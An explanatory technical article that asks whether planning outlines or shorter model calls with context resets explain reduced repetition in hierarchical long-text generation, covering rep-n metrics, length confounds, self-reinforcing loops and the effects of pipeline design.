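# Whether planning or shorter model calls explain reduced repetition in hierarchical text generation

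## Hierarchical writing pipelines, the two explanations, and how repetition is counted

In hierarchical text generation, a language model produces a long document in two stages. It first outlines what each part should contain, then writes the document part by part from that outline. Developers use the method for stories, articles and research reports of several thousand words or more. According to *Planning Beyond Text* (2026), a paper on narrative generation, most approaches to long stories use some form of "Plan-and-Write". When Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LongWriter*, asked eight models for texts of up to 30,000 words, the longest outputs were about 2,000 words. Writing in parts was a way around that limit, which is part of the method's appeal.

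The method also has a reputation for making long texts less repetitive. People usually credit the outline, because parts with different purposes should not cover the same ground. The method also has the model write in many short stretches instead of one long one, often without the earlier text in its context. Repetition tends to grow as a single output gets longer, so the short stretches might explain the reduction instead.

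### How a pipeline writes

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text in its context, and a decoding rule picks one. The new token joins the context and the next step begins. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, write the probability of a whole text as a product of these steps:

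p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random, usually from the more probable tokens. With either method, everything the model has written so far becomes input to what it writes next. This makes self-reinforcement possible, where a phrase becomes more probable each time it is repeated in the context. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) studies this effect by feeding models the same sentence repeatedly.

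A call is one request to a language model and the text the model returns. At the start of a call, the context contains only what a person or program put in the prompt, so nothing carries over from an earlier call unless the prompt includes it.

A hierarchical pipeline is a chain of such calls. Suppose the premise is that a lighthouse keeper finds an entry in the logbook that she did not write. A first call might return this outline:

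1. Marta, the keeper, finds the entry and studies the handwriting.
2. She stays up the next night and hears a boat.
3. She rows to the village and looks for the same hand in the parish register.
4. She leaves the stranger a reply in the logbook.

The program then makes four more calls, one for each item, and each asks for about 1,000 words. It joins the four replies in order into a story of about 4,000 words. Each reply is called a segment, and so is the matching stretch of a story that a model wrote in a single call. For example, words 1,001 to 2,000 of such a story are its second segment. Real pipelines can be much larger. *WebWeaver* (2025), a system for writing research reports from web sources, writes a report of about 26,000 tokens in 25 writing steps, from an outline of about 4,000 tokens.

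The pipeline's builder must decide how much of the story so far to include in each prompt. When the model writes Marta's trip to the village, the prompt might contain both earlier segments in full, a summary of them, the last few hundred words, or just the outline. The visible history is the earlier text that the model can see while it writes the current segment. A context reset means starting a call with some or all of the earlier text removed from that history. Existing systems differ widely. AgentWrite, the pipeline of Bai and colleagues, passes every earlier paragraph to the next call, while *Re3* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2022) passes a summary of recent events and only the last passage word for word.

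A pipeline can use short calls without resetting the context. Short calls and context resets often occur together, but they are separate design choices and could affect repetition differently.

### Two explanations for one difference

According to the short-call explanation, a pipeline that produces a less repetitive story than a single long call does so because each call is short or sees less earlier text. A loop that would have started after 3,000 words never starts if the call ends at 1,000, and a phrase that is missing from the context cannot make the model more likely to repeat it.

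According to the planning explanation, hierarchical generation reduces repetition because the outline sets in advance what each segment says. In Marta's story, the first segment covers the discovery of the entry and the third covers the parish register, so the model has a different subject to write about in the third.

The two are compatible, and both could be at work in the same pipeline. The trouble is that the obvious experiment, a full pipeline against one long call, changes the outline and the calls at the same time. Take some invented scores, where a higher percentage means more repetition:

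| | One long call | Many short calls |
|---|---|---|
| No outline | 25% | ? |
| Outline | ? | 15% |

The experiment tests only two of the four combinations of outline and call length. If short calls without an outline also score 15%, and a single call with an outline still scores 25%, then the short calls account for the whole drop. If those two scores are reversed, the outline accounts for all of it. If both are 25%, the outline and the short calls reduce repetition only in combination, and if both are 15%, either one alone is enough. The two known scores are the same in every case, so running the experiment on more stories would make the ten-point gap more certain but wouldn't show what causes it.

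Published comparisons often test one whole writing procedure against another. *WebWeaver* compares hierarchical writing with what it calls "brute-force writing" on two collections of research-report tasks. The scores measure overall performance, and the gap between them reflects the combined effect of every difference between the two procedures.

Even a more careful design can fail to separate planning from the number of calls. Song (2026), in *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs*, ran seven writing frameworks on the same underlying model, so differences between models can't explain the results. But the frameworks with an outline still tend to make more calls. The plainest framework without an outline makes one call, while the two most elaborate with an outline make three to five and four or five. One framework without an outline makes two calls,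 but it uses the second to revise the text. Song also kept each framework's own sampling temperature, which controls how randomly tokens are chosen and ranged from 0.1 to 1.0. This matters for repetition because Welleck and colleagues credit random sampling with a large drop in repeated text compared with greedy decoding. Song presents the comparison as observational and leaves causal questions to experiments that remove one component at a time.

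### What counts as repetition

Readers complain about repetition in several different situations, and there is no reason to expect outlines or shorter model calls to affect them all equally.

The crudest kind of repetition is the word-for-word loop, such as "the light turned, and the light turned, and the light turned". Such loops still happen, but they are no longer typical of model output. Welleck and colleagues found that 43% of the n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) in a 2019 model's greedy continuations were repeats, against 0.5% in continuations written by people. In *Suri*, Pham, Sun and Iyyer (2024) generated long texts with five models, also using greedy decoding, and found that between 1% and 5% of the texts contained a run of ten tokens that occurred three or more times.

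Restated content is harder to catch because the wording changes. Marta's third segment might open by explaining again that she had found a strange entry in the logbook, but share almost no phrases with the first segment. Stock phrases repeat wording in passages whose content is otherwise new, as when all four segments end with Marta feeling, for the first time in years, that she was not alone. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024), which compares common scores for repetition, describes such "canned" wording across documents as easy to notice but hard to display in a large collection.

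Where repetition occurs matters as much as what kind it is. Within-segment repetition is wording or content repeated inside one segment, and cross-segment repetition is wording or content that already appeared in another segment. *What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) made a similar distinction for chatbots, using "internal repetition" for a bot repeating itself within an utterance and "external repetition" for repetition across its own utterances, and controlled the two separately.

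Work on stories has mostly distinguished repetition within a story from repetition between stories. *Content Planning for Neural Story Generation with Aristotelian Rescoring* (2020) reports the share of repeated three-word runs within a story as a measure of fluency, and repetition between stories as a sign that the model tells much the same story whatever the prompt. A pipeline also divides each story into segments, so text can repeat within a segment or between segments. A single figure for the whole story combines a loop inside Marta's second segment with a sentence that her first and fourth segments share, though a short call could prevent only the loop.

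### Counting repeats with rep-n

The usual count for word-for-word repetition goes by the name rep-n. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* (2020) states it in full and takes it from Welleck and colleagues:

rep-n = 1 − (distinct n-grams / all n-grams)

A text of L tokens has L − n + 1 n-grams. The nine words "the door was locked and the door was cold" contain eight pairs, of which six are distinct, because "the door" and "door was" each occur twice. So rep-2 is 1 − 6/8, or 25%. There are seven runs of three words, six of them distinct, so rep-3 is 1/7, or about 14%. All six runs of four words are different, so rep-4 is zero. As n increases, rep-n counts less of the ordinary reuse of common words and more specifically measures longer stretches of copied wording.

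In *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) equivalently describe rep-4 as the fraction of 4-grams that have already appeared in the same sequence. Every occurrence of a 4-gram after the first counts as a repeat, so the number of repeats is the total number of 4-grams minus the number of distinct ones. They report that 95% of a set of BBC news articles had a rep-4 of 1.92% or less, and they call a generated text repetitive if it scores above that.

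Not all papers measure repetition the same way. Pham and colleagues count an n-gram as repeated only from its third occurrence, and report the share of texts with at least one such n-gram. This measure treats a text with one small loop the same as a text that is entirely a loop, whereas rep-n would give them very different scores. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not comparable.

These counts miss content that is restated in different words. If a text repeats in new words that Marta finds the entry, rep-4 barely changes. Human readers can notice this kind of repetition. Pham and colleagues trained one model in two different ways and had readers compare the resulting texts. The two versions had similar n-gram counts. A run of ten tokens was repeated in 3% of texts from each, and a run of five in 29% of texts from one and 24% from the other. Yet readers often complained of "repetitive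 ideas" in one version and preferred the other. A person who calls a text repetitive may be responding to a repeated plot point rather than repeated wording.

Such labels can reflect a text's general quality as well as its repetition. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* cites earlier work in which quality influenced people's judgments of diversity. A reader may, for example, mark a story "repetitive" because it is dull. Asking readers to identify which passages repeat each other helps, and also shows whether the repetition is within a segment or across two.

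Automatic judges are cheaper, and a model can in principle check for restated content in any text that fits its context, but the results so far give reason for caution. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) reports a test in which 10, 20 or 30 copies of the last four tokens were appended to good texts. Several scores based on the probability a model assigns to a text rated the damaged versions higher. Four years later, Zhang and colleagues found that a score of this kind also improved as texts became more repetitive.

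Model judges, which read a text and answer questions about it, have also agreed poorly with people on long texts. Pham and colleagues asked three 2024 models whether generated stories met given requirements. The best matched the majority of human readers 39% of the time, and the worst 13%. The task was not repetition detection, and newer judges have since been released, so these figures don't estimate how badly a current judge would do, but they are a reason to check a judge against human labels before relying on it. Song lists other biases that persist in model judges, including biases toward wordy answers and toward the judge's own output. The bias toward wordy answers matters here because restating a point is one way to make a text longer.

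### Why longer texts score worse

Rep-n rises with the length of a text, even when nothing is wrong with the text. It can therefore distort a comparison between texts of different lengths, even if everyone uses it correctly. By the ten-thousandth token, a writer has already used many ordinary n-grams, and the next sentence will repeat some of them.

Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, isolated the effect by removing the writer altogether. They drew words at random from one fixed distribution, so that short and long samples came from exactly the same source, and computed the share of distinct words. It fell sharply as the samples grew. They also give a formula for the simplest case, in which each of V words is equally likely. The expected number of distinct words in a sample of C words is

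V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C]

With their vocabulary of 30,522 entries, the formula gives about 984 distinct words in a sample of 1,000, which is a rep-1 of 1.6%. Rep-1 rises to 6.3% in a sample of 4,000, with about 3,749 distinct words, and to 14.7% in a sample of 10,000. Each word is drawn independently of the others, so this ninefold increase comes from length alone.

Human writing also scores as less diverse when the samples are longer. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* scored a sample of news articles, which averaged about 450 words, and then scored only the first three sentences of each, about 76 words. Its n-gram diversity score adds up the share of distinct n-grams for n from one to four, so a collection without any repeats would score 4. The openings scored 3.04 and the full articles 2.64, but the lower score is not evidence that the journalists began to loop after the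 third sentence. (The score pools all the articles, so some of the repetition is between articles.) The paper concludes that scores are not meaningfully comparable when length differs. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) makes the same point about instruction-tuned models, which look less diverse partly because they write longer answers.

Differences in length can bias a comparison against pipelines. Bai and colleagues saw almost no repetitive content when they tested single calls, but those outputs ended at around 2,000 words. AgentWrite's outputs, which run to 20,000 words, occasionally restated earlier paragraphs. Because the lengths differ so much, these observations do not show that pipelines cause repetition. Likewise, a lower repetition score for a short single-call text would not show that outlines are harmful.

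Studies account for text length in several ways. The simplest is to cut all texts to the length of the shortest, which *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* does while calling the method crude. *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023) reports its n-gram scores at fixed sizes for the same reason. Liu and colleagues divide the number of distinct words by the number their formula predicts. Across ten dialogue systems on one data set, this raised the rank correlation with human ratings of diversity from 0.42 to 0.62, though on Twitter data the corrected score still fell with length. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) uses a collection of 800,000 generated stories and ranks each new text only against stories with the same number of words.

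*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) argues that scores from model judges cannot be reliably adjusted for text length. Its training procedure instead penalises changes in length, so that the texts are comparable without adjustment.

The best available way to compare repetition in a pipeline and a single call is to have both write to the same total length. Trimming the longer text afterwards is second best because it removes the ending. Cross-segment repetition has the most chance to appear there, since the last segment has the most earlier text to repeat.

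### Splitting the score into two parts

A single rep-n for the whole text still mixes repeats inside segments with repeats between them. Fortunately the score comes apart exactly. Cut the text into segments and leave out the few n-grams that straddle a boundary (for runs of four tokens there are three at each boundary, so nine in a text of four segments). Let N be the number of n-grams that remain, u_k the number of distinct n-grams in segment k, and U the number of distinct n-grams in the whole text. Then rep-n is (N − U)/N, and adding and subtracting the sum of the u_k gives

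rep-n = (N − sum of u_k)/N + (sum of u_k − U)/N

The first term, the within-segment part, counts every occurrence of an n-gram after its first in the same segment. The second term, the cross-segment part, counts every segment after the first in which an n-gram appears. It can't be negative, because the merged list of distinct n-grams can't be longer than the segments' separate lists combined. Suppose a phrase of exactly n tokens occurs three times in Marta's first segment and twice in her last. That makes five occurrences and four repeats. The within-segment part counts three of the repeats, two in the first segment and one in the last. The cross-segment part counts the fourth, because the phrase appears in a second segment.

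A text might have four segments of 1,000 n-grams each, with 900 distinct n-grams in each segment and 3,000 distinct n-grams overall. The within-segment part is then (4,000 − 3,600)/4,000, or 10%, and the cross-segment part is (3,600 − 3,000)/4,000, or 15%. They add up to 25%, which matches the 1 − 3,000/4,000 given by the definition.

Someone who scores each segment separately and averages the results gets 10% and never meets the other 15%. The mistake is easy to make with a pipeline, because its output arrives in separate pieces. The table sets the text just described beside an invented single-call text, cut at the same places:

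| | Distinct n-grams in each segment | Distinct n-grams overall | Within segments | Across segments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 900 | 3,000 | 10% | 15% | 25% |
| Single call | 800 | 3,000 | 20% | 5% | 25% |

The pipeline has halved the average repetition score for individual segments, but the finished story contains just as many repeats as before. They now occur across segments instead of within them.

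The cuts have to fall at the same points in both texts, because cutting a text into shorter segments turns some within-segment repeats into cross-segment ones without changing a word. The baseline for cross-segment repetition is also above zero, since some words recur across segments without any copying. In the random samples from Liu and colleagues' formula, four segments of 1,000 words have a within-segment rep-1 of 1.6% and a total of 6.3%, which leaves 4.7% across segments. The baseline for real prose will differ for each n and each genre, and human-written texts of the same length, cut at the same intervals, are the natural source for it.

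## How repetition builds up within one long call

When a model writes a long story in one call, the context grows with each sentence, and so does the number of phrases the model can copy. Either change could increase repetition. Because the two normally grow together, simply comparing short and long outputs can't separate their effects. Resetting the context can't either, because it reduces both.

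### How a phrase becomes a loop

Suppose Marta's story contains the sentence "The light turned over the water." Some paragraphs later, the model starts another sentence with "The light turned", and the context already contains an example of how those words continue. Names and set phrases recur in ordinary prose, so copying from the context is often a good guess. The model therefore gives "over the water" a higher probability than it did the first time. If it writes those words again, the context contains two examples and the probability rises further. Eventually the copied sentence may become the most probable continuation at every step, and greedy decoding then keeps repeating it.

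The rise makes a run of copies much more likely. For illustration, suppose the chance that the model follows the sentence with a copy of it is 5% at first, 30% after one copy and 70% after two. The probability of three copies in a row is then 0.05 × 0.30 × 0.70, or about one in 100. If the chance had stayed at 5%, the probability would have been 0.05³, or one in 8,000.

The experiments in *Learning to Break the Loop* measured this self-reinforcement directly. (The paper credits Holtzman and colleagues with observing the feedback loop earlier, in individual cases.) The researchers took a model with 750 million parameters and 3,000 sentences: 1,000 from Wikipedia articles, 1,000 from books, and 1,000 strings of randomly chosen tokens. They put each sentence into the context 100 times in a row and recorded three quantities at every copy:

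- The average token probability is the mean probability that the model gives to the sentence's tokens. For the nth copy of a sentence of L tokens, it is TPₙ = (1/L) × Σ P(token of copy n | all the text before it).
- The rate of increased probability is the share of tokens that are more probable than they were in the first appearance of the sentence.
- The winner rate is the share of tokens that have become more probable and are also the model's top choice, so that greedy decoding would pick them.

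When a sentence appeared a second time, more than 90% of its tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. This held even for the random strings, so the effect does not depend on the sentence making sense. All three quantities rose with further copies and then levelled off.

Sentences that were more probable to begin with rose in probability faster and ended higher. This makes a model's own writing especially prone to loops, because greedy decoding fills the context with the sentences to which the model assigns the highest probability. According to the paper, sampling helps because it puts less probable sentences into the context and sometimes picks a token that breaks the pattern.

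The same paper proposes a training remedy called DITTO. It continues a model's training on artificial texts in which one sentence repeats over and over, and penalises the model according to this formula:

loss = −log(1 − |P(token in copy n) − λ × P(token in copy n − 1)|)

The loss is smallest when each token is λ times as probable as it was in the previous copy. With λ = 0.5, a token with a probability of 0.4 in one copy has a target of 0.2 in the next and 0.1 in the one after. The retrained models repeated themselves less and did not get worse at predicting ordinary text. Training can therefore weaken self-reinforcement, and its strength in a 2022 model is a poor predictor of its strength in a current one.

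Feeding a model 100 copies of a sentence is also artificial. In *Penalty Decoding*, Zhu, Hao and Wang (2023) instead let GPT2-XL, a model with under two billion parameters, write freely. They counted how often an n-gram was more probable at its next occurrence than at the one before. With greedy decoding, this happened for 37.8% of all four-token runs. With top-p sampling, which here drew only from the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability, it happened for 1.7%. Part of that gap arises because four-token runs seldom recur under sampling, and the percentages are shares of all n-grams, not only repeated ones. Zhu, Hao and Wang only conjecture that the effect exists in larger models.

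### Inserting a word and counting its return

In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026) tested the same mechanism in speech models that listen and speak at the same time. They took 20 conversations for each of two models, Moshi and PersonaPlex, and stopped each one at least 30 seconds before the model began to repeat itself. They then forced the model to say "purple" 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 times, let it speak freely for 20 seconds, and measured how much of its speech was that word, excluding the forced occurrences.

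Neither model produced "purple" without the insertions. The word's share of PersonaPlex's words rose steeply up to four insertions and reached 28.4% after 32. Its share of Moshi's words also rose with more insertions but stayed below 10%. The topic of conversation is unlikely to explain the repetition, because "purple" was absent from the preceding two minutes. However, the test used only conversations that later became repetitive, so the effect may be weaker in others.

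Kim and colleagues also tried to stop the repetition by making recently used words less probable. In replays of up to an hour, 65% of Moshi's runs became repetitive without this penalty and none did with it. A change to Moshi's memory helped almost as much. Both models normally keep only about the last four minutes of the conversation in memory and discard the oldest entry whenever a new one arrives. When the researchers kept the first entry but otherwise discarded entries as usual, only 10% of Moshi's runs became repetitive, even without the penalty. Self-reinforcement therefore can't be the whole explanation for the loops.

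### What starts a loop

Self-reinforcement better explains why a model keeps repeating a phrase than why it first repeats it. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, looked for a difference between the two. They had a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model continue the openings of 16,000 human-written sentences using greedy decoding. It fell into a loop in 82% of cases. For each loop, they made a second prompt containing only the repeated passage, pasted in twice. The model produced the same loop from both prompts, so any difference had to come from how it entered the loop.

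After the ordinary prompts, the model gave the repeated passage a high probability from the first cycle. After the pasted prompts, the probability began much lower and rose sharply around the second cycle. Attention heads are the parts of a model that bring information from earlier tokens into the prediction. Two heads contributed to the repetition in both conditions, but after an ordinary prompt they did not peak until the second cycle, when the context contained enough copies to imitate. Other heads were strongly active in only one condition.

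This suggests that something else starts the loop and copying then keeps it going. However, Mahaut and Franzon chose the ordinary prompts because they led to repetition, which could account for some of the model's early confidence. The differences between the conditions were also smaller in a 70-million-parameter model.

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested several open ones on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They counted an answer as looping if some run of 30 tokens occurred at least 20 times, a far stricter standard than most measures of repetition use. At low temperature, a model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its answers, and a related one with 32 billion looped in 37%. Most models looped more on harder problems, and one looped in 51% of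 its answers to the hardest problems and 13% of its answers to the easiest.

Looping largely disappeared at high temperatures, and several instruction-tuned models without long reasoning rarely looped. Looping rates also fell with model size, so they probably overstate looping in today's largest systems.

One test by Pipis and colleagues comes close to holding the context fixed. They cut off a small model's reasoning just before its final loop and gave that text to the larger model whose output had been used to train the small one. The larger model continued with greedy decoding and did not loop. Both models had the same text in context, and so the same number of tokens, which means the difference in looping came from the models.

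To explain the repetition, the researchers trained a small model on a route-finding puzzle. At each junction, the training examples moved towards the goal 70% of the time and went back to the start 30% of the time. One junction had five exits, and the model could not learn which was right, so it split the 70% among them, giving each about 14%. Going back, at 30%, became the most probable single move, and under greedy decoding the model did it repeatedly. In general, if a model can't tell n options apart and an easy move, such as going back, has probability p, the easy move is the most probable whenever p > (1 − p)/n.

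Something similar may happen when a model writes fiction, since generating another description of the lighthouse is easier than generating what Marta does next. An outline that supplies the next event could then prevent a loop from starting, which would favour the planning explanation. Nobody knows yet how well the puzzle carries over to prose, and Pipis and colleagues describe it as too simple to capture real reasoning models.

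In another version of the puzzle, all exits were equally good, but the model still tended to favour the same exit each time it came back to the junction. Its top choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits, which self-reinforcement might explain. Its second choice was also the same on 60% of them, and copying earlier moves can't explain that, because greedy decoding never takes the second choice.

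Self-reinforcement then made the loops harder to leave. When one in every 1,000 training examples was a pure loop, the model's probability of going back climbed towards 100% as a loop went on, but it stayed roughly constant without those examples. A small amount of repetitive training text may be enough to produce the rising probabilities that *Learning to Break the Loop* found.

### Whether longer outputs repeat more

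Pham and colleagues offer a direct comparison of long and short outputs. They made their two long-writing models from Mistral-7B-Instruct, one by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and one by a preference-based method called I-ORPO, and compared them with three existing models. The table gives the share of texts with a repeated n-gram, by their standard of at least three occurrences:

| Model | Average length in tokens | Texts with a repeated 5-gram | Texts with a repeated 10-gram |
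|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | about 1,100 | 12% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | between 1,100 and 1,500 | 26% | 2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | just over 1,500 | 31% | 5% |
| Trained with SFT | about 4,800 | 29% | 3% |
| Trained with I-ORPO | about 5,100 | 24% | 3% |

The trained models wrote more than four times as much as the Mistral model they started from, and at least twice as many of their texts contained a repeated 5-gram. The percentages of texts with repeats are not corrected for length. However, length matters less between models than one might expect, since Llama and Mixtral had about as many texts with repeats as the trained models did, even though their texts were less than a third as long.

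To correct for length, Pham and colleagues then divided each text from the two trained models at 2,048 tokens and calculated the percentage of repeated 5-grams before and after that point. The percentage did not rise in the later part, and they conclude that their models do not degenerate into repetition in longer texts. This is good evidence that not every long call gets steadily more repetitive. But the percentage is an average, so a few texts could have fallen into loops late on without raising it much.

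The result also applies to models that the researchers had picked partly for low repetition. As training increased from one pass through the data to five, the models' texts became longer and contained more repeated 5-grams. The researchers read 30 texts from each stage and chose the second pass as the best compromise.

Repetition can also make a text longer. A model in a loop may never produce the token that ends its output, and so stop only at the length limit. Zhu and colleagues suggest this as a reason greedy decoding often produced longer texts than other methods. Comparing early and late parts of the same text, as Pham and colleagues did, largely avoids mistaking this effect for an effect of length on repetition.

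Even a real increase in repetition towards the end of a text would not prove that long contexts are harmful. Suppose that a model has a 1% chance of falling into a loop in every 100 words, no matter how much it has written, and never gets out. The chance that it is in a loop is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, after 1,000 words and 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%, after 4,000 words. Later parts of the text would be more repetitive only because the model had more time to get stuck.

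### The number of tokens or what they contain

To separate these causes, an experiment must change the length of the context without changing its content, or vice versa. Most such experiments measure whether a model answers correctly, so they provide only indirect evidence about repetition.

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that a longer input can by itself worsen a model's performance. Padding problems with up to 30,000 tokens of blank space lowered the accuracy of two smaller models by as much as 17% and 20%, but Gemini's score on a set of school mathematics problems rose by 8.6% at 30,000 tokens.

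A later study, *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), questions whether such padding is neutral. It examines a related method, masking, in which the filler takes up space but the model can't attend to it. In a test of finding information in 32,000 tokens of text, masking the filler lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points, while leaving the same filler unmasked did not lower it. The paper argues that masking creates long gaps between positions, a pattern absent from the model's training.

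Blank space was also a poor control for length. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, a small model scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of ordinary, irrelevant text, and 36.0% with the same amount of blank space. Testing with blank space alone would therefore suggest that length is very harmful, even though ordinary text of the same length lowered the score by less than two points.

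Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, kept the length the same and changed the content. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers supplied both the plan and the dictionary, so a model could not fail by planning badly. They then edited the record of the model's earlier answers to make a chosen share wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100.

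Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct, which points to an effect of length. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, which length can't explain. On this task, models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfectly accurate for up to 100 turns when the earlier answers were correct, but earlier errors still made them less accurate.

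Sinha and colleagues studied wrong sums and did not measure repetition, but their findings resemble self-reinforcement because in both cases the model's own output makes more of the same output likely. The resemblance is limited, since Qwen3 models that reason before each answer were not affected by earlier errors, even when every answer in the record was wrong. One possible reason is that the record leaves out their earlier reasoning, so they work through each turn afresh. The models that Pipis and colleagues studied looped inside a single stretch of reasoning, with all their earlier reasoning still present.

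Added text can also affect some parts of a task more than others. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) had models process items while keeping a written count that they read and updated at every step. Inserting extra blocks of text damaged the count far more than the processing of each item. A model writing a story must similarly keep track of what the story has already covered. If it loses track, it could explain the logbook entry twice, even if repetition hasn't made any phrase more probable.

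Kim and colleagues varied how much recent conversation their speech models could keep (the context window) and measured repetition directly. The time before the models fell silent or produced gibberish grew roughly in proportion to the window's length. The time before they began to repeat themselves varied widely and had no clear relation to the window. Together with the "purple" experiment, this favours content over the number of tokens as a cause of word-for-word loops, though so far only in two speech models.

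### What removing earlier text should do

These causes lead to different predictions about a context reset. They differ most clearly if the comparison includes a context in which unrelated prose of the same length replaces the earlier text:

| Main cause of repetition | Earlier text removed | Unrelated prose of equal length in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reinforcement | Less repetition | Less repetition |
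| Number of tokens in the context | Less repetition | Little change |
| Tendencies that the model brings to every call | Little change | Little change |

If self-reinforcement is the main cause of repetition, removing the repeated phrase from the context should return its probability to about where it started, while removing pages that never contained it should have little effect. Keeping only the latest passage could preserve a loop if that passage contains it. Moshi and PersonaPlex continually discard old speech and still repeat themselves, as expected if the most recent words cause most of the reinforcement. In the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns did reduce the effect of past errors.

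A reset can also reduce repetition by ending loops, even if they are just as likely to start. In the example with a 1% risk of a loop starting in each 100 words of normal writing, a model that writes 4,000 words in one call spends an average of about 18% of the text in a loop. If a reset every 1,000 words ends any loop in progress, the average drops to about 5%, because no loop can last beyond the segment it starts in.

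If the number of tokens in the context is the main cause, any large enough cut should reduce repetition, whatever text is removed. The benefit should also be greatest late in a long story, and small in models that handle long contexts well.

Resetting the context would not remove tendencies the model has in every call. If the model assigns a high probability to ending a scene with "for the first time in years, she was not alone", it will do so again in the next segment, whether or not the earlier use is in its context. Removing the earlier text could then reduce loops within each segment but leave the same sentence at the end of all four.

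## What changes when a text is written in many calls

Dividing a story into several calls does not by itself change the text. If every call receives the original prompt and everything written so far, with nothing added, the model gives each token the same probability as it would in one long call. Any difference between the text from a pipeline and the text from a single call must therefore come from something else the pipeline changes.

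### Why splitting alone changes nothing

Let c be the prompt and x₁ to xₙ the tokens of the story. As before, the probability of a story written in one call is a product with one factor per token. With the prompt included, the factor for token k is P(xₖ | c, x₁, …, xₖ₋₁).

Suppose a program stops the model after token m and starts another call with the prompt and the first m tokens as its context. The first call supplies every factor up to P(xₘ | c, x₁, …, xₘ₋₁), and the second continues the same product from P(xₘ₊₁ | c, x₁, …, xₘ). The story's probability is unchanged, so greedy decoding would produce the same text, and sampling would produce each possible text as often as a single call would. The same is true for any number of calls.

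Loops also carry over between calls when each call receives the full history. If Marta's story is looping at word 1,000, the next call receives the loop in its context and continues it. In the earlier example of a 4,000-word story, four calls with the full history would spend 18% of the text in a loop, just as one call does, so the drop to 5% came entirely from the reset.

The equality holds only under some technical conditions. The new call must continue the raw text instead of answering a new message, and the text must convert back into the same tokens. The decoding rule must depend only on the context. A repetition penalty that counts only the words of the current call would break the equality, because its count would restart after each cut. Servers also introduce small rounding differences between calls. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) consider these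 differences a possible trigger for failures but far too small to explain the large swings in length they observed.

The reason each call stops also matters. A program that cuts the model off after a fixed number of tokens preserves the equality. Most pipelines instead let the model run until it produces a special end token. In a single call, that token would end the story, but a pipeline drops it and calls the model again, which adds text that the single call would never have contained.

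### What a new call usually brings with it

Many pipelines shorten, summarise or leave out the earlier text in each new call. This reset ends loops and removes wording that the model might copy into a later segment, but it can also increase restated content because the model may no longer have what the reader already knows. For example, if the call for Marta's trip to the village contains no earlier text, the model may explain the strange entry again in new words, which rep-4 would mostly not count as repetition.

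Pipelines also tend to repeat the instruction in every call. In a single call, the story grows until thousands of tokens separate the instruction from the next sentence. A new call puts it close to the new text again, often next to an outline item. That may keep the model on task and so reduce repetition within the segment. However, starting every segment from the same few sentences risks repetition across segments. If each prompt opens with a lighthouse keeper and an entry she did not write, the model may introduce both each time.

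Developers train chat models on conversations in which special markers separate the user's messages from the replies. A new call normally opens a new reply, and replies often begin with an introduction and end with a summary. A model that writes each segment as a complete reply may therefore give all four of Marta's segments a conclusion, which adds repetition across segments. But a marker also interrupts a run of repeated sentences, which might help the model stop repeating them even when the copies remain in its context. Both effects are conjectures, since pipelines usually change the markers together with the rest of the prompt.

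A model's conversational habits can disrupt a long text. He et al. describe one failure in which Qwen2.5-7B was supposed to write a diary covering 40 days. It instead wrote three short chapters of a fantasy story, added a question from an imaginary user who wanted more detail, and stopped.

A new call usually sets a new length target, and the models that Bai and colleagues tested handled small targets much better than large ones. They traced the models' output limit of about 2,000 words to the examples used in fine-tuning. From a collection of 180,000 examples, they made three training sets by leaving out replies longer than 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words, and they trained the same base model on each. The longest outputs were about 600, 900 and 1,800 words, respectively. Only about 0.1% of the replies in the full collection were longer than 2,000 words. The base model's earlier training had included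 much longer texts, but that was not enough to make it write long outputs after fine-tuning. When the researchers added 6,000 long examples to the fine-tuning data, the new models could write between 10,000 and 20,000 words in one call.

Splitting a request for 4,000 words into four requests for 1,000 therefore keeps each one within the lengths that such a model has learned to write. But requests beyond that limit mostly produced short texts rather than repetitive ones. Repetition may depend more on whether the word target suits the material. A low target ends the call before a loop can run for long, but a target that is too high for its outline item could increase repetition. If the model has 1,000 words to fill with Marta studying the handwriting, it may describe the handwriting three times.

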